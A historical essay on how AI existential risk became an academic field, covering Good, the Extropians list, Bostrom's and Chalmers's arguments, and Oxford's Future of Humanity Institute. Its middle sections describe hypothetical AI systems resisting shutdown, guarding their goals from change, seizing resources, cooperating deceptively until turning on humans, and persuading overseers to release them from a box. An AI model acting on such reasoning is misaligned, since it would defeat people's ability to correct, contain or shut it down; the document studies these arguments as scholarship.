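# How existential risk from AI became an academic subject at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

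## The ideas before the universities took them up

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently destroy its long-term potential. Around 2000, many of the people who worried about it knew one another from mailing lists and small conferences. Between 2005 and 2016, they and their allies set up research centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and published papers in refereed journals and a book with Oxford University Press.

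An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, whether the cause is a machine, a virus or an asteroid. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, which need not end humanity. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if civilisation never recovered. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that an AI able to improve AI would set off rapid, self-reinforcing growth in ability, which could lead to superintelligence. Many writers call this the singularity, and the philosopher David Chalmers treats the two names as synonyms in *The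 Singularity: A Reply*. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

### I. J. Good's argument of 1965

The central argument about existential risk from AI is older than the internet and came from a statistician writing in an academic book. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The chapter fills 58 pages of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, published by Academic Press, and gives Good's addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good had already presented the material to specialists. His footnote, reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, mentions talks at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting the following January.

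Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Other writers often omit this proviso, which amounts to the alignment problem, but an excerpt on Gizmodo from a book by James Barrat includes it.

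The first round of improvement follows from the definition, because a machine better than everyone at everything is better than everyone at designing machines. An explosion also requires an assumption about the size of later gains. Ability keeps climbing if each gain makes possible another at least as large. But if each gain is only half the size of the one before, all the later gains together never add up to more than the first. People have argued ever since about which assumption is right.

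Alan Turing had raised the worry before Good did. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes him warning in 1951 that a thinking machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and that humans would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still switch it off. Neither man gained a following among academics. Most of Good's chapter concerned other things, such as networks of neurons, meaning and information retrieval; by his table of contents, the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value runs to about four pages. For the next four decades the discussion went on mainly in popular books, in science fiction and, eventually, online.

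### The mailing lists

Much of the online discussion of these ideas took place on the Extropians mailing list. Its members were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond their natural limits. A co-founder of the Extropy Institute, the group behind the list, recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students started the institute with no money. Some Extropians had ties to universities. Max More, the founder of Extropianism, finished a philosophy doctorate at the University of Southern California in 1995, according to Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism*.

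Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded Oxford's institute, joined the list in the 1990s, as Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), other members included Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist whom Bostrom later hired, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had quit high school to teach himself. In September 1998, members spent two weeks discussing the singularity as described by Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction author who had popularised the word, and Vinge joined in. The surviving selection of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a debate about whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

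Only a minority were interested in the dangers at this stage. Bostrom (1998), in a message headed *Re: Doomsday Argument is Overemphasized*, told the list that he would like risks and downsides to have "a much more prominent place within transhumanism", which suggests that they were not prominent then. Yudkowsky wanted to go faster. In 1999 he launched a separate list, and his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, said it was for people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) gave a target date of 2010 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*.

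According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, another list, SL4, opened in February that year for discussion of superintelligent AI and existential risks, and in July Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An early notice from Yudkowsky, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, lists its subjects as AI that could understand and modify itself, the singularity, and "Friendly AI", meaning goal architectures for benevolence. Friendly AI is the forerunner of what researchers now call alignment. Risk later became the institute's main concern. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe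 from an intelligence explosion, and traces the idea to Good.

### Bostrom's paper of 2002

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which gave the field its central concept, came out of these circles, though he was by then in the philosophy department at Yale. The paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

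Bostrom then divides existential risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", humans live on but never develop into posthumans, his word for beings with greatly enhanced minds and lifespans. In a "shriek", they reach posthumanity, but only a narrow and undesirable form of it. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. The scheme assumes transhumanist values. It counts a permanent halt to technology as a crunch, so a world of ordinary humans who survived indefinitely without advancing would have suffered an existential disaster, which many people who fear extinction would dispute.

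AI is fourth on the list of bangs, which Bostrom ordered roughly by probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He describes a programming mistake in which people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Later papers broke this reasoning into two general claims, the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources).

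In 2002, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from all causes combined, below 25%, and called this his subjective opinion. He also argued for getting superintelligence early, because it would help against the other dangers. Good in 1965 and Yudkowsky in 2000 had also wanted it soon.

Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002) began as a talk to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom asked Foresight's readers for comments and wondered whether the paper might become a white paper for them. In May Bostrom (2001) announced a "presentable version" on the Extropians list. Oxford's repository lists the 2002 paper as a peer-reviewed journal article, and Bostrom thanks several anonymous referees in it.

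The journal had similar roots. Bostrom founded it with David Pearce in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and was its first editor-in-chief, according to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as it is now called. The first issues, according to its Journal of Evolution and Technology archive, included Hans Moravec on when computer hardware would match the brain and Sandberg on daily life among "Jupiter brains". When the economist Robin Hanson took over as editor, he looked for referees on the Extropians list, asking volunteers to give their degrees, publications or projects (Hanson 1998, *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*).

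The journal puts its historical acceptance rate at roughly 20%, so the refereeing was not a sham. Bostrom's acknowledgements include established philosophers such as Peter Singer and John Leslie, but also Hanson, and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute. In February 2002, weeks before formal publication, Atkins recommended the paper to the list in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end* as one of the more definitive works in the area. The paper's referees were anonymous, but acceptance by a journal that transhumanists founded, edited and helped to referee was not a hard test of whether anyone else would accept the argument.

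### The charge of science fiction

Dangerous machines were familiar from science fiction, which was a problem for scholars who wanted to study them. Wilks calls artificial superintelligence a staple of the genre and points to HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer in *2001*. Ideas also passed from futurists into fiction. The Extropy Institute co-founder remembers the novelist Charles Stross saying that the ideas in *Accelerando* came from years of reading the Extropians list. *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, noted that the idea was still treated with derision in some quarters, and called that attitude a mistake.

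The charge that these scenarios came from fiction is weak, since a scenario can be true even if a novelist thought of it first. A better version of the charge is that the subject had no data and no settled method, and that a critic could not easily show any given scenario to be wrong. Bostrom partly conceded this. He described the subject as unavoidably speculative, suggested that this helped explain why so few people worked on it, and complained that there was more scholarship on the dung fly. He also distanced himself from the scenarios in films. In a footnote, he rated the chance that humanity will perish in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability as extremely small.

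People lost money and jobs because of the charge, whether or not it was fair. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his history of the institute that Bostrom founded at Oxford, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with none of these. Outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels. At his own interview in 2005, for example, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the Oxford philosophers and mentioned that he could design websites, by Ough's account. The small staff also felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, sometimes on less relevant topics that brought in money.

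Getting work refereed was even harder. Bostrom founded a journal that welcomes subjects which, in its own words, many mainstream journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". This was a good reason to start the journal, but outsiders could also discount its papers because mainstream journals avoided their subjects.

### What makes up scholarly standing

Scholarly standing is the credit a claim gains from universities, referees, publishers, funders and other scholars. It has at least six parts, and different people grant them after checking different things.

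A university post shows that an appointment panel thought highly of the person, often for work in an established discipline, but it is little evidence of whether any particular claim the person later makes is true. Peer reviewers assess the claim itself, or at least the paper, and how much their judgment is worth depends on their knowledge and independence. Publication by an academic press shows that a publisher with a scholarly reputation to protect backed the book, perhaps partly because it expected the book to sell.

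Whether funding is a sign of academic recognition depends on whether it was awarded competitively. A panel that awards a research grant has compared the proposal with others seeking the same funds, whereas a philanthropist who already believes in the cause has not, though the gift may be larger. A degree course is a slower form of recognition, because a faculty has to decide that there is a body of material worth examining students on. Those students then supply the next generation of researchers.

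The sixth part, and the hardest to arrange for oneself, is use by outsiders. Scholars with no stake in the group cite the work, test it or build on it, even if only to refute it. Good had an academic affiliation and an academic publisher, but for decades outsiders made very little use of his work. In 2002 Bostrom had a post at Yale and published in a peer-reviewed journal he had founded himself. By 2005 he was at Oxford and published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) in the same journal. A Pearson Longman textbook on academic writing reprinted it in 2011.

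### Timeline, 2005 to 2026

Most of the dates up to 2024 come from Sandberg and Ough.

- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford with money from the entrepreneur James Martin.
- November 2006: FHI helps to start Overcoming Bias, the blog from which the forum LessWrong later grows.
- 2008: FHI hosts a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković bring out a book of essays on the subject.
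- 10 May 2010: Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, lectures at Oxford on the intelligence explosion.
- January 2011: FHI holds its first conference explicitly about AI.
- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) starts at Cambridge.
- 2014: Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: FHI researchers receive $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.
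- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) starts at Berkeley.
- 2018: The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, grants FHI £13.3 million.
- March 2020: Toby Ord of FHI publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers.
- 2020: Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
- 2021: FHI's AI governance team leaves the university and becomes an independent organisation.
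- January 2023: Bostrom apologises for a racist email that he sent to the Extropians list in 1996.
- 16 April 2024: Oxford closes FHI.
- 2026: The Cambridge and Berkeley centres remain.

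## The first scholarly papers and volumes on AI catastrophe, 2008 to 2013

In 2008, publishers that transhumanists had not founded began to print the arguments from the mailing lists. Over the next five years, these arguments appeared in an Oxford University Press book, the proceedings of a conference, several journals and a Springer volume. Some of the editors were friends or colleagues of the authors, and others had no ties to them. None of this work was published at the main machine-learning conferences.

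### A book chapter and a conference paper

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) for Oxford University Press. The book covered AI alongside supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war, and Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote the foreword. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the biases that distort people's judgment of risk and a 38-page chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".

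In much of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky warns against imagining machines as people. One example, which Bostrom (2012) later quoted in *The Superintelligent Will*, is the old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found such women attractive and did not ask whether a giant insect would. Yudkowsky thought that people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to be kind or cruel. An AI indifferent to humans might still kill them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

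Editors of a volume like this usually invite and judge the chapters themselves, while the press assesses the book as a whole. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky since their days on the Extropians list. Oxford's publication of the book is therefore good evidence that it met a scholarly publisher's standard, but weaker evidence that a sceptical computer scientist had checked the AI chapter line by line. According to Sandberg, FHI's conference on global catastrophic risk that year also covered AI as one topic among several, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. Sandberg considers the conference a milestone in building an academic community around these risks.

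Also in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in the proceedings of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He asked what could go wrong with a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. The robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody had told it to value its own survival, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its game. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in advanced AI systems of almost any design, unless the designers took specific steps against them.

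Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin edited the proceedings for IOS Press. Conference reviewers work quickly, and these belonged to a small community that already believed AGI was possible, at a time when most AI research had narrower aims. But they had little reason to welcome a warning that their own projects might be dangerous, so their acceptance of the paper is some evidence of its merit.

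### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, brought the subject more philosophical prestige than anyone before him. He wrote *The Singularity* after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the 59-page paper in 2010. He wrote that others had discussed its main themes many times, mostly outside universities, and that he wanted to make the reasoning more rigorous and bring it to philosophers and scientists. He referred readers to a book-length web document by the Singularity Institute, which he said covered how to give an AI the right values in much more depth than he did.

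Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he pictures as being as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

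If all three are true, superintelligence will follow. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who expects slow progress can still accept the argument. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

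Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, notably John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

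The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, at least on its own, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers thinks that learning algorithms and artificial evolution are extendible, and that if emulation came first, the emulated brains would help people find an extendible method.

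Good's argument appears at the third premise, where Chalmers turns it into a proof by induction. He starts with the first machine that is cleverer than its creator and calls the gap between them δ. If every machine in the series can create another that is cleverer by at least δ, the series eventually exceeds any given level of intelligence. To avoid some technical problems, δ can be a ratio instead of a difference. With gains of 10% per generation, for example, 49 generations are enough to multiply ability a hundredfold.

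Like Good's version, the argument then depends on whether the gains continue. Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He admits that it may fail. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it began. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, partly because small differences between people already make large differences to what they design; Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing of importance.

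Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. At one discussion of the paper, according to *The Singularity, Again*, a speaker suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science. That link is a substantial assumption, and Chalmers said it was an open question how closely such abilities are connected. He found the connection more plausible for science than for happiness.

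He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines might choose not to build the next system. But when he raised this with cadets and staff at the American military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then build it first.

### The replies

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalls agreeing with Chalmers at the closing party of a consciousness conference in Tucson that the talk would suit a special issue. The journal eventually devoted two issues to it, with Awret as guest editor and both invited and submitted commentaries. Unlike anonymous referees, the critics signed their names and published their objections, and Chalmers had to answer them in print.

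Chalmers answered the 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he counts nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. By his rough tally, four articles wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity, eleven leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were thoroughly sceptical. This is poor evidence of what academics in general believed, because people who find a subject silly seldom write articles about it. Chalmers complains that four of the seven thorough sceptics did not really address his premises. Prinz (2012) argued that humanity is doomed whether or not the singularity comes, and that perhaps nobody should care.

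The exchange led Chalmers to change his argument. Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom pointed out a difficulty with the appeal to evolution. Only intelligent creatures can wonder about how intelligence arose, so they would find that it had evolved on their planet even if that were an extremely rare accident. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom thought that much of the argument could survive this, but Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and rested the first premise mainly on brain emulation.

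A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the intelligence explosion argument. If people could train a superteacher, better at teaching than anyone alive, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers treated the parody as a useful exercise, and it bears directly on the proportionality thesis.

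The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that each machine improves on its predecessor by at least δ. He is right about the definition, but it does not support his conclusion. If gains shrink in practice, at some point nobody can build the next machine in the series, and the premise that one will always follow is false.

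In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), McDermott claimed that extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist only if P = NP, which means that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. This objection seems weaker, because a machine could be far better than people at research without being able to solve the hardest cases of every such problem, just as some people are far better at research than others.

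None of the 26 commentaries, including McDermott's, examined in detail what the proportionality thesis would require. Igor Aleksander came close when he suggested that returns in design capacity might diminish. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the thesis, which he thought might largely determine the prospects for a full singularity.

The fullest attack on it came twelve years later, in David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a refereed paper in *Philosophical Studies*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence and asks why growth should then continue. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The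 productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also argues that hardware is a poor guide to intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times in fifty years, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but no one would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather prediction.

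This is the strongest published reply to Chalmers, because it tests the premise on which his argument most depends against evidence. But it does not settle the matter. Computer chips kept improving even as chip research became less productive, because companies spent vastly more on it. If AI systems could do research, people could run many copies of them, which might make up for falling productivity in the same way, at least while there was hardware to run them on. Thorstad also criticizes some versions of the hypothesis that are more extreme than Chalmers's. He remarks that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, too slow for what most people mean by an explosion. But twenty years is fast enough for Chalmers, whose "soon after" means within decades. Thorstad does establish that anyone who expects such growth to last needs to argue for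 it, and that Chalmers only outlined an argument.

### From informal arguments to "The Superintelligent Will"

Chalmers mostly discussed whether superintelligence would arrive, but anyone worried about extinction also had to explain why it would do harm. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had each given part of the answer, and Chalmers had connected the question to an old dispute in philosophy. Hume held that reason does not dictate values, so an intelligent being might want anything, while Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He added that a machine need not be hostile to be dangerous, because if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

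Bostrom combined these ideas in a paper published in May 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, an established journal on the philosophy of AI. The paper rests on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach.

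The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very stupid system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom says in a footnote that his claim is about which agents are logically possible. He does not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any chosen goal.

Instrumental convergence, the second thesis, is about means. Some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

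- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: if someone changes an agent's final goal, its future self will stop working for the present one, so the agent has reason to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
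- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything.

Bostrom argued that even an agent with a modest goal could use ever more resources. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep recounting them to become slightly more certain of the number, provided it had no better use for the resources. The argument for danger combines the theses. If a superintelligence cared only about calculating the digits of pi, humans would be both a potential threat to its work and a supply of raw material. It might cooperate with them for as long as that produced the most digits and turn on them as soon as it did not, so its cooperation would be very little evidence that it was safe.

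Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in the paper. Outsiders can't tell which passages they prompted, but the paper answers objections that a philosopher would raise. The most obvious is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom argues that his thesis survives even if Hume was wrong, so that rejecting Hume is not enough to reject the thesis. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any moral belief, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs of the kind that motivate. He borrows a character from Derek Parfit who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence.

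Bostrom also described limits to instrumental convergence. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of others, or because a complicated goal takes too much storage. An agent with good advisers may not need to know much itself. Cognitive abilities can also stop being useful, as with the larval sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a suitable rock. Bostrom argues for unlimited resource acquisition mainly when a single superintelligence has no serious rivals, and concedes that nobody yet understood how competition among several would complicate the argument.

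Bostrom dropped some of Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's earlier ideas. He gave up the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their goals, he points out, but nobody has a drive to do it. Omohundro had expected self-improving systems to become increasingly like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, since it would lose little unless a clever bookmaker exploited them. The paper also gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and no timetable, whereas Yudkowsky had once given a date for the singularity.

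The caution made the theses much harder to refute, but they no longer showed that AI is likely to be dangerous. Even if a pi-calculating superintelligence is possible in principle, engineers might never produce one. Bostrom says in passing that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but he gives no argument. Similarly, resources may be useful for nearly every goal, but a given machine might not go to great lengths to get them. These questions depend on how people build AI systems, which philosophy referees were not well placed to judge. Critics pressed both points after Bostrom restated the theses in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

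### Whether a box would help

As a safeguard, Chalmers had considered a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create an AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. He concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useless if nobody observes it and can influence anyone who does. If it learned enough about human psychology, it could probably persuade them to let it out. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using in the early stages, when the systems would not yet be clever enough to do this.

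Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, took up the problem in his reply to Chalmers. He connected it with the "confinement problem" that Butler Lampson had described in 1973, which is how to stop a program from leaking information. This was one of the few places where the literature drew on an established problem in computer science.

Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, all at FHI, discussed the idea most fully in "Thinking Inside the Box", also published in 2012, in *Minds and Machines*. The paper is about an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. They reviewed ways of controlling one, from physical isolation to designing its motives, and judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Comparing proposed safeguards is closer to ordinary engineering research than arguing that there is a danger.

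### Conferences, special issues and a policy journal

FHI had meanwhile started bringing AI researchers to Oxford. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, gave a talk at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011. Sandberg recalls that participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, three years before it was published. They also filled in a questionnaire about when human-level AI might arrive. In December 2012 the annual AGI conference came to Oxford, and FHI ran a companion meeting, AGI Impacts, on the consequences of achieving AGI.

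The philosopher Vincent Müller had a large part in this. He had come to Oxford for a programme on the impacts of future technology that began in 2011, and Sandberg describes him as a key member of the FHI team. Müller was guest editor of the issue of *Minds and Machines* that contained "The Superintelligent Will", and he later edited an issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2014, with papers from AGI Impacts. Both journals use referees, and academics often edit special issues that include work by colleagues, but Müller worked alongside some of the people whose papers he selected. The *Minds and Machines* issue also included an essay by a sceptic, Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising AI since the 1960s and denied that its early successes were first steps towards human-level intelligence.

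*Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published in 2012, was more independent, since none of its editors, Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, came from FHI or the Singularity Institute. Members of the Singularity Institute contributed as part of its deliberate effort to publish academically, but the editors also printed signed responses by critics after many of the chapters. The editors defined a singularity hypothesis by a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will lead to a break in human history. Thorstad adopted this definition in order to attack the hypothesis.

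In 2013 Bostrom published "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" in *Global Policy*, a journal for political scientists and policy specialists. The paper revises his 2002 paper for this new audience and covers existential risks in general, with AI as one example. It replaces the earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It also makes the moral argument more explicit. If Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 10⁸ lives on average, a hundred times the benefit of saving a million people for certain.

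The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if one gives people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today and is willing to act on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Moral philosophers disagree about both. Publication in *Global Policy* brought the question limited recognition by showing that editors in another discipline thought it suited their readers. It did not strengthen the case for AI risk, since the calculation applies equally to asteroids.

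### Few readers in machine learning

Philosophers did reasonably well at checking whether the arguments were valid and the definitions held up. They were less able to judge whether a learning system would have a clear final goal, or whether improving it would get progressively harder. Machine-learning researchers knew more about these questions, but they published mainly at their own conferences, such as NIPS and ICML, where none of the works described here appeared. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, both serious AI researchers, did reply to Chalmers, but they were among his four most enthusiastic commentators and so were unlikely to supply the missing criticism.

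The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, whose report appears in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In a passage quoted by Thorstad, the panel regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" at the expense of a broad range of other opportunities and challenges. The panel was criticizing priorities rather than refuting Good or Bostrom, but its view helps explain why the papers appeared where they did.

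In September 2013, FHI hosted a conference in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI. The keynote speaker was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

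## Oxford: the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2019

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which brought Russell to Oxford in 2013, started in 2005 with three paid researchers besides Bostrom and enough money for three years. By 2019 it had about 40 staff. Sandberg, one of those three researchers, wrote the fullest account of its growth, but warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI published the account, and Oxford's repository lists its review status as "Reviewed (other)", not as peer-reviewed.

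Ough, a journalist, interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff, and he is more critical of how they dealt with the university. His reporting is a useful but limited check, because he draws on Sandberg's history and most of his sources had worked at FHI. The university responded to his detailed questions with the short statement it had already issued about the closure.

### A small part of a very large gift

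James Martin made his fortune in information technology and wrote more than a hundred books, including one on how computers would change the world. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy at the time. He heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's fundraisers. People at FHI also used to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a donor dinner. Ough treats this as lore because Martin died in 2013 and Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when.

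By Sandberg's figures, FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of Martin's gift, through what is now the Oxford Martin School. Martin spoke up for the institute whenever he visited. His belief that this was a "make or break century" was close to Bostrom's own, so his support is weak evidence of what a sceptical scholar would have thought. Oxford contributed by accepting an institute with this remit and housing it in the Faculty of Philosophy, which gave its researchers Oxford posts and an Oxford affiliation on their papers.

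The Martin School wanted FHI to look out for long-term, overarching problems while its other institutes worked on specific ones. FHI had another ally in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded in 2003, with which it shared offices in Littlegate House, a labyrinthine building in the city centre. Practical ethics was already an accepted part of philosophy, and the centre interpreted the subject broadly enough to include global policy and future generations. FHI also had personal ties to Oxford philosophy, as Sandberg and Bostrom both lodged with Derek Parfit.

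Bostrom did not require his staff to teach, but he gave them contracts of only two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying that the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual people. He guesses that about 30% of these hires were offered an extension.

### Papers that other academics would recognise

The early staff felt they had to produce what Sandberg calls "academically legible" work. Their first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money and dealt with the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took on cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. The staff produced what the contract required and tried to protect some time for the questions that interested them more.

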